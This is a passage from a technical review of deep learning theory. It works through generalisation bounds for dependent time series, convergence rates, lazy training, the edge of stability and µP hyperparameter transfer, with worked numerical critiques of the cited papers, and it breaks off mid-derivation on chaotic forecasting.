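Some series can be proved to mix exponentially. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, 2026) considers series in which each value is a function of the last d values plus independent noise. Such a series mixes exponentially if the noise can take any value and the function's absolute value is at most λ times the largest absolute value among the last d values, plus a constant, with λ below 1. Large values then tend to be followed by smaller ones. But these conditions leave the mixing rate c unknown, and a guarantee depends heavily on c.

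The step from mixing to a guarantee is called blocking. Gahtan and Bronstein give an example with about 18,000 training windows from the series above. Each window consists of 32 consecutive values and the next value, which the network must predict.

1. Cut the windows into consecutive blocks of d + 1 windows and keep only the first window of each block, the anchor. For m windows, this leaves B = m/(d + 1) anchors.
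2. Compare the anchors with B truly independent windows. Each anchor comes d + 1 steps after the previous one, so replacing it with an independent copy changes the probability of any event by at most β(d + 1). Replacing all but the first changes it by at most (B − 1) β(d + 1).
3. Apply an ordinary bound for independent examples. If it fails with probability at most δ for independent windows, it fails with probability at most δ + (B − 1) β(d + 1) for the anchors.

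The blocks must be long enough to keep the extra failure probability small. Gahtan and Bronstein choose d so that β(d + 1) is about 1/m, which takes about 45 steps here. The windows are 32 steps long and overlapping windows are not independent, so d increases by 32 to 77. This leaves about 230 anchors from the 18,000 windows, and the extra failure probability is about 0.008 if C₀ is 1.

The same rule, applied to 18,000 windows from series with other correlations, gives these counts:

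| Lag-one correlation | Effective sample size for the average | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12,000 | 450 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 230 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 17 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 1 |

All four series are exponentially mixing, so that property alone is a poor guide to how much data the proof can use. At a correlation of 0.2, most of the loss comes from the window length.

Blocking also makes the test-set bound valid for dependent windows. For a frozen network and 18,000 test windows from the series with correlation 0.8, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.081 with 230 anchors, compared with 0.009 if the windows were independent. The wider margin is still useful to a traffic planner, but the planner has to know the mixing rate.

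### A bound for temporal convolutional networks

Gahtan and Bronstein apply the argument to temporal convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the time axis and use only present and past values. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound holds for all networks in the class at once:

|true error − anchor error| ≤ C L R b sqrt( D ln(2p) / B ) + 3 sqrt( ln(2/δ) / (2B) ).

D is the number of layers, p is the filter width, L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, b is the largest possible Euclidean norm of an input window, and C is a constant of at most 11.3. R measures the size of the weights. It is calculated by adding up the Euclidean norms of the filters in each layer, then multiplying these sums together. The term containing R is a Rademacher complexity bound of the same family as the spectral bound.

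The last term alone is 0.27 for 230 anchors and δ = 0.05. It would be 0.03 if all 18,000 windows were independent.

The term with R is much larger. For a network with two layers and filters of width 3, it is about 6.7 × L × R if b is 4.7, the typical length of a window in this series. If the network's outputs and the targets stay within 2.5 of zero, which is three standard deviations, L is 0.4 and R has to be below 0.4 for the term to be less than 1. Gahtan and Bronstein use 32 filters per layer. If each filter had length 1, R would be 1,024 and the bound would be about 2,700.

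The paper emphasises that the bound grows only like √D with depth D. This holds if R stays fixed, but R is a product over the layers. In the same example, going from two layers to four multiplies √D by 1.4 and R by a further factor of 1,024.

The bound also concerns the error on the anchors, not the training error that people usually report, as Gahtan and Bronstein acknowledge. They prove only that the two differ by at most 1 − B/m, which is 0.987 in the example and too large to be useful. Users can train the network on every window, because the bound covers every network in the class however it was chosen, but they then have to measure the loss on the 230 anchors.

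A union bound seems to be enough to close this gap, although they suggest that closing it requires further assumptions or a different way of averaging the losses. The first anchor can be any window in the first block, so there are as many sets of anchors as windows in a block. If the bound holds for all these sets at once, it holds for the average of their errors, which is the full training error apart from a few leftover windows. In the example, the blocks have to grow from 78 to 98 windows to keep the total failure probability small. Each set then has 183 anchors, and the last term rises from 0.27 to 0.45.

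### The experiments on simulated series

Gahtan and Bronstein trained 288 networks on simulated autoregressive series. They used four correlations between 0.2 and 0.8, six effective sample sizes between 500 and 16,000, four depths between two and eight layers, and three random seeds. They trained on the first 80% of each series and tested on the rest. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, so no forecaster could get a mean squared error below 0.25.

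The bounds were orders of magnitude larger than the measured gaps between test and training error. The gaps shrank faster than the bound's 1/√N, falling roughly as the effective sample size to the power −1.21 at a correlation of 0.2 and −0.89 at 0.8. They grew more slowly with depth than √D.

The plotted bounds should be larger still. Gahtan and Bronstein explain that the spacing between anchors must include the window length, but the spacing they describe for the plot omits it. At a correlation of 0.2 and an effective size of 2,000, this puts the anchors six steps apart, so neighbouring windows share 26 of their 32 values. At a correlation of 0.8, the upper limit on the extra failure probability exceeds 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Gaussian noise also violates the assumption that the inputs are bounded, and the calculation uses a typical window length instead of the maximum.

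They put the most emphasis on a comparison of series with equal effective size. At an effective size of 2,000, the average gap was 0.018 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.074 for 0.2. They conclude that stronger dependence can improve generalisation when the amount of information is the same, and that comparing series of equal length hides this.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 and an effect size of about 1.5, but the standard deviations it lists (0.036 and 0.081, with 12 runs in each group) imply a p-value of about 0.045 and an effect size of 0.9. The 12 runs also combine four depths, so they are not repeats of one experiment.

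A simpler explanation for the difference is that the network trained on the more correlated series has six times as much data. To reach an effective size of 2,000, the series with correlation 0.8 needs 18,000 points and the one with correlation 0.2 needs only 3,000. Effective sample size is the right count for estimating an average, but raw length may be better for fitting a forecaster to an autoregressive series. If a linear model with w weights is fitted by least squares, the expected gap is about 2wσ²/N, whatever the correlation. Here σ² is the variance of the noise. A linear model would thus have a gap six times smaller on the longer series, and the measured ratio is about four. Deep networks are not linear models, so this doesn't settle the matter, but the extra data could account for the whole effect.

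Another weakness is that training stopped when the test loss had not improved for 20 passes through the data. The test data therefore influenced which network was chosen, so the measured gaps are probably too small. This affects the shorter series more, because their test sets have only about 600 points.

An appendix fits a straight line relating the gaps from all 288 runs to the shape of the bound. The intercept is 2.57, about 35 times the larger of the two average gaps above. This fit hardly confirms that the gaps follow the predicted scaling, although Gahtan and Bronstein believe it does.

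They also trained networks on electrocardiograms from a public archive. The gap fell like N^(−0.79), again faster than the bound, which was again far too large. They could not match effective sample sizes here, and any count of anchors is a guess, because nobody knows how strongly a heartbeat signal depends on its past. A heartbeat is nearly periodic, so one stretch of the signal may help predict beats far ahead.

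### When dependence fades slowly

In some series, correlations decay as a power of the time lag rather than exponentially. If they decay so slowly that their sum is infinite, the series has long-range dependence. *Mixed moving average field guided learning for spatio-temporal data* (Curato, Furat and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this affects a guarantee.

One approach to forecasting data on a grid, such as a sequence of satellite images, assumes that each value is a weighted sum of random shocks from its past. Only shocks inside a cone contribute, so the area that can influence a pixel widens further back in time. The forecaster for a pixel therefore takes its inputs from the same cone. The approach relies on a condition on how covariances fade with distance, which is weaker than mixing. For some families of such fields, the rate of fading can be estimated from the data, which removes one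 of the practical obstacles to blocking. The guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound.

Their example has 20,000 frames, a loss capped at 1, and a linear forecaster with three inputs that training picks from a list of 100 candidates. For 20,000 independent examples, the finite-class formula would give a margin of 0.014. As in blocking, they use only examples that are far enough apart in time:

| Type of dependence | Frames between examples | Examples left | Bound on the gap |
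|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range | 92 | 217 | 0.98 |
| Long-range | 8,742 | 2 | 9.40 |

The short-range bound is barely below the cap, and the long-range bound is vacuous. Both fields are stationary (their statistical behaviour never changes), so the difference comes only from how slowly the dependence fades.

The spacing is extreme because the first proof multiplies the remaining dependence by a factor that grows like e^(3√m), where m is the number of examples. A second proof avoids this factor. For the short-range field, it allows a spacing of 34 frames and gives a bound of 0.21 with 588 examples. For the long-range field, it gives a worse bound than before, 27.51 with 17 examples.

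Much of the loss in the long-range case comes from the method of proof. If the correlation at distance k is 1/(1 + k), the kind of decay in the example, the formula for the variance of an average gives 20,000 frames an effective size of about 1,100, whereas the proof keeps only two examples.

Curato and colleagues also obtain a bound of 839 for the long-range field by raising the cap on the loss to 1,000. They correctly count it as non-vacuous because it is below the cap, but it is of little use because always predicting the field's average would presumably give an error far below 839.

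The examples involve 100 linear models, not deep networks. The theorems cover any forecaster with a finite Lipschitz constant, which includes many neural networks, but the bounds on dependence grow with that constant. Curato and colleagues describe computing the constant for a deep network as a complex numerical task and leave it to future work.

### When the behaviour of the series changes

Like the test-set bound, blocking fails when the source of the data changes, for example because a new bridge opens. This is true however far apart the anchors are, because all the windows from before the opening reflect the old traffic patterns. Ordinary rush hours are also a problem, unless the theory treats the time of day as an input or takes whole weeks as its examples.

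Gahtan and Bronstein mention an alternative by Vitaly Kuznetsov and Mehryar Mohri, who in 2014 added a term for the change itself, called the discrepancy. Give each past time t a weight q_t, with weights that add up to 1. For every model f in the class,

future error(f) ≤ weighted average of the past true errors of f + Δ,

where Δ is the largest amount by which the future error of any model in the class exceeds its weighted past error. This inequality is true by definition. The remaining work is to bound the past true errors by the measured ones, which the earlier tools can do. For one fixed model with independent losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of sqrt( ln(1/δ) × (sum of the q_t²) / 2 ). Equal weights on n past hours make the sum 1/n, which is the usual formula.

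Choosing the weights involves a trade-off between Δ and the margin. Suppose no model's true error changes by more than 0.0001 per hour. If the weights are equal over the last w hours, Δ is at most about 0.00005 × w, and the margin at 95% confidence is 1.22/√w. With w = 10,000, their sum is 0.51, nearly all of it from Δ. The sum is smallest, about 0.08, when w is about 530. So under drift, adding old data can make the guarantee worse, which never happens with the bounds for stationary data.

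Nobody can measure Δ directly, because it involves the future. One can estimate it by comparing older data with the most recent stretch, but this assumes that the near future resembles that stretch. An abrupt change such as the bridge violates the assumption at the moment when the forecaster most needs a guarantee. (Prediction intervals can keep their average coverage under drift by adjusting as errors arrive.)

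### How fast the error can fall

The bounds above limit the gap between two errors. Theorists have also worked out how fast a network can approach the best possible forecaster as data accumulate (statistical convergence).

The usual model is a true function f₀ of d inputs plus unpredictable noise. For a forecaster, the inputs might be the last d values of the series. The excess error is the average squared difference between the network's output and f₀. The smoothness r is roughly the number of derivatives f₀ has. The networks use ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero.

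Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, describe the trade-off behind the rates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with W weights and n independent examples has

excess error ≲ W/n + W^(−2r/d).

The first term is the cost of estimating W weights from n examples. The second is the squared distance between f₀ and the nearest network of that size. It follows from a result of Yarotsky (2017), that approximating every function of smoothness r to within ε takes about ε^(−d/r) weights. The two terms are equal when W is n^(d/(2r+d)), and the excess error is then

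n^(−2r/(2r+d)).

The exponent is close to 1 for a very smooth function of few inputs and close to 0 when d is much larger than r, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. About 3.2 grid points along each input are enough to approximate a function with r = 2 to within 0.1, which makes about 320 points for 5 inputs and 10²⁵ for 50. With 18,000 independent examples, the formula gives an excess error of 0.013 for 5 inputs and 0.48 for 50, ignoring constants.

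Two recent papers extend such rates to time series. Wu proves one for a single exponentially mixing series. *Mixed-Frequency Time Series Forecasting via Depth-Separable Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) proves one under a weaker dependence condition, for a network that forecasts quarterly economic figures from quarterly, monthly and daily data. The table compares the rates for r = 2, and its last two columns show how many times more data it takes to halve the excess error.

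| Result | Excess error falls like | Exponent, 5 inputs | Exponent, 50 inputs | Data to halve it, 5 inputs | Data to halve it, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent data | n^(−2r/(2r+d)) | 0.44 | 0.074 | × 4.8 | × 12,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, time series | n^(−2r/(4r+d)) | 0.31 | 0.069 | × 9.5 | × 23,000 |
| Wu, time series | n^(−r/(r+d)) | 0.29 | 0.038 | × 11 | × 67 million |

The slower rate that Wang and colleagues attribute to dependence over time comes from their proof method, which would give the same exponent for independent data. The proof bounds the excess error by twice the largest gap between training and true error over the whole class, and that gap shrinks like sqrt(W/n) instead of W/n. Balancing sqrt(W/n) against W^(−2r/d) gives their exponent.

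Wu's rate also matches the one he credits to Farrell and others (2021), a standard reference for ReLU networks, which suggests that dependence worsens the rate only by logarithmic factors in this setting. We would expect this from blocking, since with exponential mixing the number of anchors is m divided by something proportional to ln m. The differences between the rows of the table probably come more from the proofs than from the data.

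### Escaping the curse, and the size of the logarithms

Fifty inputs are not many for a forecaster, since a traffic model that takes twelve hourly readings from each of five sensors has 60. If the rates for 50 inputs applied to real tasks, deep networks would need impractically large amounts of data.

The networks' success is usually explained by the structure of functions met in practice. Suppose a function of 50 inputs first combines them in groups of five, then combines the ten results in groups of five, and finally combines the last two. Each step has at most five inputs, so if each is also smooth, the convergence rate is the one for five inputs. Schmidt-Hieber (2020) is the main reference for ReLU networks on such compositional functions, and Gloter and Yoshida note that under such structural conditions ReLU networks can converge faster than wavelet estimators, an older method. Wang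 and colleagues' theorem also allows for such structure, so its rate depends on the hardest single step and not on the total number of inputs.

That traffic or the economy has this structure is an assumption about f₀, which nobody observes. Without this structure, the curse of dimensionality remains, because Yarotsky's result gives a lower bound on the number of weights as well as an upper bound.

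The rates also don't give the size of the error for a given n, because each theorem contains logarithmic factors and unknown constants. The logarithmic factors alone can outweigh the powers of n. For 5 inputs and 18,000 time steps, the power of n in the bound by Wang and colleagues has a value of 0.05, but it is multiplied by a logarithmic factor of about 160. In Wu's bound on the root-mean-square error, the power of n has a value of 0.25 and the logarithmic factor, (ln n)⁴, is about 9,200. Their product does not fall below 1 until n reaches about 10⁶⁰.

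Such theorems could still guide design, since they specify how a network should grow with the data. Suh and Cheng cite the rule that depth should be proportional to the logarithm of the sample size. In Wu's theorem, depth grows at the same rate, and for 5 inputs and r = 2 the width grows like n^0.36 times a logarithm. The proportionality constants are unknown, so an engineer cannot tell from the rule whether 18,000 points call for three layers or thirty. Wu also restricts the theory to networks with fewer weights than examples, which excludes many networks trained today. Wang and colleagues choose the depths and widths in their theorem to balance the two kinds of error, but they choose the number of past quarters and the sizes of the intermediate outputs by testing forecasts on held-out data.

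All these rates assume that the network fits the training data as well as any network of its size can, which Suh and Cheng call a strong assumption. Wang and colleagues prove their theorem for the exact best fit but train with Adam, a standard gradient method, and stop early. Wu's theorem allows for an imperfect fit. If the network's training error is θ above the lowest possible, the bound on the root-mean-square error increases by an unknown constant times √θ, so a shortfall of 0.01 adds 0.1 times that constant. Applying this result requires knowing the lowest possible training error, and for a class of deep networks that usually takes a separate theorem about training convergence.

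## Training convergence proofs for very wide networks, and the tuning rules that followed

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved an influential convergence theorem for training networks with one hidden layer.

### The theorem and its proof

Their network has m hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) × ( a₁ σ(w₁·x) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x) ),

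where σ sets negative numbers to zero. Each weight vector w starts at random, with independent Gaussian entries. Each a is a random sign, +1 or −1, which training leaves alone. Gradient descent works out how the total squared error on all n training examples changes with the weights and moves them a little way downhill. The step size η, also called the learning rate, sets how far they move.

The theorem assumes that every input has length 1, that no two inputs are parallel and that the labels are bounded. If

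m ≥ C n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³) and η ≤ c λ₀ / n²

for some constants C and c, then with probability at least 1 − δ, after every number of steps k,

squared error after k steps ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)^k × squared error at the start.

So the training error falls to zero at least geometrically. The probability is over the random starting weights, not the data. The number λ₀ measures how easy it is to tell the inputs apart.

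The proof follows the predictions instead of the weights. If u_i is the network's current prediction for example i and y_i is the correct value, then for very small steps

rate of change of u_i = sum over all examples j of H_ij × (y_j − u_j),

H_ij = (x_i·x_j) × share of hidden units that are active on both x_i and x_j.

A unit is active on an input if w·x is not negative. An error on example j changes the weights of the units active on j, which also shifts the prediction for example i if the two inputs are similar and share active units.

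H is this network's neural tangent kernel, evaluated on the training examples. In general, the kernel of two inputs is the inner product of two gradients, which describe how the output for each input responds to every weight. If H never changed and its smallest eigenvalue were λ₀, every part of the error would decay exponentially at a rate of at least λ₀. Du and colleagues show that H hardly changes in a wide network:

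1. At the start, H is an average over m random units, so for large m it is close to its expected value. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the entries of this expected matrix as x_i·x_j × (π − angle between x_i and x_j) / (2π). Its smallest eigenvalue is λ₀.
2. As long as the errors keep shrinking, no weight vector can move further than √n × (starting error) / (√m λ₀). A wider network needs less movement because more units share the work.
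3. H changes only when units switch on or off for some example. If no weight vector moves further than about δλ₀/n², so few units switch that the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2. The errors therefore keep shrinking, and the limit in step 2 still holds.

The required width comes from making the limit in step 2 smaller than the limit in step 3. The starting error, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors, is about √(n/δ). Substituting it gives √m > n³/(λ₀² δ^(3/2)), and squaring both sides gives the n⁶ in the width requirement.

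### How wide is wide enough

For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. Since λ₀ is at most 1/2, dividing by λ₀⁴ multiplies this by at least 16, and a failure probability of 5% multiplies it by another 8,000. The required width is therefore at least about 10²³ units, before including the constant C.

Overlapping traffic windows would require a still wider network. The smallest eigenvalue of the 2 by 2 kernel matrix for two inputs is 0.5 when they are at right angles, but 0.027 when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99. If a dataset contains such a close pair, its λ₀ is at most 0.027, so the factor 1/λ₀⁴ is at least 1.8 million, compared with 16 for the pair at right angles.

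Training would also be slow. If the constant c is 1 and λ₀ is 0.5, the step size for 1,000 examples is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the theorem guarantees that the squared error falls to a thousandth of its initial value only after about 55 million steps.

Du and colleagues tested the mechanism on 1,000 random points with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, their weights moved less and fewer of their units switched. These results support the argument but cannot confirm the sixth-power width requirement, which for 1,000 points means about 10¹⁸ units, too many to train. The theorem guarantees zero training error on random labels just as it does on real data, so it has little to do with forecasting.

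A more careful analysis reduced the required width, as expected. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) cites a 2021 proof by Quynh Nguyen for deep networks "with Linear Widths". The proof does not track which units switch on and off. It needs only one wide layer, whose width must grow linearly, quadratically or cubically with the number of training examples, depending on how the weights are initialised. In the linear case, 1,000 examples need a width of around 1,000 times a constant, which may be practical.

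### Lazy training

A more serious problem than width is that the kernel argument relies on the weights barely moving, so the hidden units end up computing almost the same random features they started with.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that this near-linear behaviour comes from the scale of a model's output rather than its width. Take a model with one weight w and output α(w² − 1). Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and has to bring the output to 1. With α = 1, w has to move to 1.41, and the slope of the output with respect to w grows by 41%. With α = 100, w only has to move to 1.005, and the slope grows by 0.5%, so the model behaves almost exactly like a straight line in w. Chizat and colleagues call this lazy training, and they prove that essentially any smooth model whose output starts at zero becomes lazy if its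 output is multiplied by a large enough number.

The factor 1/√m makes the network of Du and colleagues lazy. With m = 10,000 units, the output can change by about 1 when every unit moves by about 0.01 in a coordinated way. If the factor were 1/m, every unit would have to move by about 1 for the same change, and the network would not be lazy at any width.

A lazy network is a linear model built on fixed features, so proving that its training converges is comparatively easy. However, lazy training made predictions worse in experiments by Chizat and colleagues. In one, a network with 100 inputs learned from data generated by a network of only three units. Its error on new data grew as they made its training lazier, until it matched the error of the linear model. Convolutional image classifiers also got worse when trained lazily. They conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success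 of deep networks on difficult tasks.

In the lazy limit, theorists can calculate the average error of linearised networks on new data, and the results match experiments, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear. But they say linear theory often greatly overestimates how much data a network needs, because it leaves out feature learning.

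### Real training at the edge of stability

Most convergence proofs for gradient descent also assume that the step size η is small enough for every step to reduce the loss. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is approximately ½Sx², where S is the curvature and x is the position relative to the minimum. One step of gradient descent turns x into (1 − ηS)x. With η = 0.01 and S = 150, the factor is −0.5, so x shrinks. With S = 250, the factor is −1.5, so x jumps across the valley and lands further from the minimum each time. The limit is S = 2/η, or 200 in this example.

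The sharpness is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction. The usual convergence proofs apply only if the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, where η is the learning rate.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training many kinds of network, using the whole training set at every step. The sharpness usually rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down from step to step but still fell in the long run. When they reduced the step size mid-training, the sharpness rose again to the new, higher limit.

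Avoiding this regime is possible but very slow. When a VGG-type image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Keeping sharpness below the limit therefore requires a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps, although the limit on sharpness at that step size was only 12.5.

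The experiments are consistent with the theorem of Du and colleagues. In the theorem's setting, the sharpness is at most about n/2, which is 500 for 1,000 examples, so any step size below 0.004 would be stable. The theorem's step size is 8,000 times smaller than that if c is 1. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wider networks, and in the infinitely wide lazy limit it does not rise at all. The theorem covers a different kind of training from the experiments, and ordinary networks behave like the ones in the experiments.

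One limitation is that when engineers train on small random batches of examples, as they almost always do, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value they can calculate from the step size. Larger steps still lead to flatter regions.

### Why training does not blow up

For a loss of ½ab² with two weights a and b, the curvature in the direction of b is a. With η = 0.01 and a = 210, which is above the limit of 200, b changes sign at every step and grows in size by 10%. The slope of the loss in the direction of a is ½b², so each step also lowers a by 0.005b². Once b has grown to 10 in size, that is 0.5 per step, and about ten steps later a is below 200 and b starts to shrink.

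Damian and others showed in 2023 that the same thing happens in general, with oscillation in the sharpest direction pushing the weights towards regions of lower sharpness. The classical analysis misses this because it leaves out the third-order terms of the loss.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, use this idea to derive a differential equation, the central flow, that describes the path of training with the oscillations averaged out. The loss falls steadily along this path even when the measured loss jumps about. The equation accurately predicts the smoothed loss curves of practical networks trained with plain gradient descent or with RMSProp, a method that adapts the step size of each weight. However, the derivation is informal, covers only training on the full dataset, and does not explain why sharpness rises.

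Formal proofs for this regime exist only for much simpler problems, and a similar theorem for a practical forecaster is still far off. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves convergence while the sharpness stays very close to 2/η. The earlier results it lists concern losses such as (xy − a)², where x and y are the only two weights, or other functions of the product xy.

### Scaling the settings with the width

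Theorists who studied infinitely wide networks also found a way to choose training settings, which has been far more useful than the convergence theorems. The best learning rate depends on the size of the network. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 units. Searching for the best rate requires many training runs, which are too expensive for the largest models.

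*Tensor Programs V* explains the cause with a tiny linear network, f(x) = (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights and x is a single number. In the standard set-up, the entries of U start with variance 1 and those of V with variance 1/n, so the size of the initial output does not grow with n. One training step with learning rate 1 changes V to V + θU and U to U + θV, where θ depends on the error and does not grow with n. The new output contains the term θ(U·U)x, and U·U is about n, so one step changes the output of a network of width 8,192 about 32 times as much as that of a network of width 256.

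Dividing the learning rate by n stops this, but then U hardly changes, and the network is lazy. Giving the layers different settings solves both problems. If V starts with variance 1/n² and has learning rate 1/n, while U has learning rate n, the two large terms become θ(U·U)/n and θn(V·V). Both are about θ for any width, and both layers learn.

The general rule, called the maximal update parametrisation (µP), keeps the effect of each layer's updates about the same size at every width. The table shows how the settings depend on the width n, leaving out constants that the user tunes once.

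| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance, standard | constant | 1/n | 1/n |
| Starting variance, µP | constant | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate for plain gradient descent, µP | n | constant | 1/n |
| Learning rate for Adam, µP | constant | 1/n | 1/n |

The standard set-up uses the same learning rate for all three kinds of weight. The entries for Adam follow from the fact that it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient is. A hidden unit adds up n inputs, so if all its weights move by η in a coordinated way, its value changes by nη, and η has to shrink like 1/n. The input layer of a language model, the embedding, only looks up a list of numbers for each token. Its output is not a sum of n terms, so its learning rate can stay the same as n grows.

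In transformers, µP also changes the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on each other token. It divides them by the dimension of the vectors being compared instead of by the square root of that dimension.

### Tuning GPT-3 on a small copy

With µP, a team can search for good settings on a narrow copy of a model and use them unchanged on the full-size one. The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The search ran on a copy with a width of 256 and about 40 million weights, and took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

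| Measure | Settings from the small copy | Original settings, re-run | GPT-3 with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |

In HellaSwag, the model chooses a plausible ending to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word. Overall, the model did about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size.

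Two other differences between the models could each account for some of the improvement. The re-run with the original settings used a different attention mechanism by mistake. The µP model kept diverging, so the team trained it with more precise arithmetic than the re-run.

A smaller experiment on translation is better evidence, because it repeated the whole search 25 times. The same computing budget covered 64 settings on a model a quarter as wide, or five on the full model. The median translation score was 35.33 when the settings were chosen on the small model and 35.00 when they were chosen on the full one. Copying settings from the small model without µP made training diverge.

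Some settings do not carry over. The best values for dropout and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, depend on both the amount of data and the model size. The best spread of starting weights changes with depth, and transfer across depth failed for one common transformer layer arrangement.

### Tests and extensions from 2025 and 2026

Nobody has proved that the best settings under µP carry over to a wider model for practical networks, although *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) states that µP "guarantees" this. The theory shows that the other possible scalings either make training degenerate at infinite width or freeze the features. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) concludes that if settings transfer under µP and learning features is an advantage, then only µP can allow transfer, but adds that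 it is still hard to determine rigorously when either condition holds. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof of transfer across widths, which covers only linear networks.

*Tensor Programs V* points out why such a proof is hard. The small model must be wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large model, but if its predictions also matched, there would be no reason to train the large model. The best settings must therefore converge at much smaller widths than the predictions. Experiments show that they do, but the paper leaves the reason as an open question.

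Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, examine the assumptions behind µP. The derivation assumes a fixed number of training steps while the width goes to infinity, but real runs have many more steps than units in a layer. It also assumes that weight updates line up fully with the layer's inputs, which never happens in practice, and that the dataset is fixed, although engineers usually use more data for larger models.

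They then tested which parts of µP matter. With a variant of Adam, µP differs from the standard set-up in four ways, and they trained language models with all 16 combinations. The standard set-up here already has a learning rate that shrinks like 1/n in every layer. Almost all of µP's advantage came from its higher embedding learning rate. With that one change, the standard set-up transferred about as well as µP, and lowering the embedding learning rate in µP made training unstable again.

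This result partly supports the theory, since *Tensor Programs V* had already warned that lowering one shared learning rate as models grow leaves the embedding almost untrained. But the result also means that three of the four changes contribute little, which the theory did not predict.

Work on other kinds of model has extended µP and found limits to it. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derives a version of µP for networks that learn to solve the equations of physical systems. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) uses µP in particle physics to tune the learning rate on one small network, but the regularisation settings do not carry over. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research finding that µP helps mainly early in training, and that longer runs need an adjusted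 weight decay.

*Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) identifies a case where hyperparameter transfer should fail. These networks store K patterns and compare each input with all of them. The usual reasoning works when many patterns contribute to the output, but when only K_eff of them do, the change in the output at each step grows like √(K/K_eff). If 100 of 10,000 stored patterns contribute, the update would be about ten times too large.

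### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues see µP and the edge of stability as signs of an emerging theory, which they call learning mechanics. Like physics, it would predict measurable averages, such as the loss or the sharpness, and experiments would test those predictions. They explicitly prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

A worst-case bound holds for every data source that satisfies its assumptions, which is one reason so many bounds are vacuous. A prediction of average behaviour can be close to the measured value, but it puts no limit on the error of the particular network that someone like the traffic planner is using.

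Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in everyday practice and that engineers still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error". Liang and Li made the same complaint about forecasters. Simon and colleagues also want learning mechanics to explain how training finds the compressible networks that compression bounds depend on.

Critics reply that the theory has mostly explained facts that were already known, and that engineers who train large language models have found little use for it. They accept µP as the main exception, but argue that one can find its scaling rules by experiment or from a toy model. They also object that learning mechanics does not try to explain which algorithms a trained network has learned, so it would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole. Others think the field still needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues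 agree, and say it needs learning mechanics as well.

The critics are largely right about µP. The linear network with two lists of weights is enough to show why the layers need different settings, and the experiments by Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that most of the benefit comes from a point that can be explained in two sentences. But when engineers use a short argument to decide which setting to change before they train a large model, that is still theory-guided design.

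The scaling laws of large models would be a harder test. The loss of these models falls as a power of the amount of data, the amount of compute and the number of weights. Simon and colleagues say that any theory of these laws should be able to calculate the exponents before anyone trains a model, and that no existing theory does so reliably in realistic settings.

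## Learned models of chaotic systems over long horizons

A network with very low training error still gets each step slightly wrong. These errors matter most in long forecasts, where a model usually takes its own output as the next input, as the Observer does, so early errors pass through every later step. The Observer's convergence theorem does not cover such forecasts.

### How a small error grows

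The usual test case is the Lorenz system, a model of atmospheric convection from 1963 with only three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Its solutions never settle down or repeat, but they stay on a butterfly-shaped set about 50 units tall, the attractor.

Suppose a learned model gets the rate of change wrong by at most δ, whatever the state, and starts from the same point as the real system. The gap between them grows for two reasons. The model's rates are off by up to δ, and once the model and the system are in different places, the real rates at those places also differ, by at most L times the gap. L is the Lipschitz constant of the real equations. So

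rate of change of the gap ≤ L × gap + δ,

and solving this from a gap of zero (Grönwall's inequality) gives

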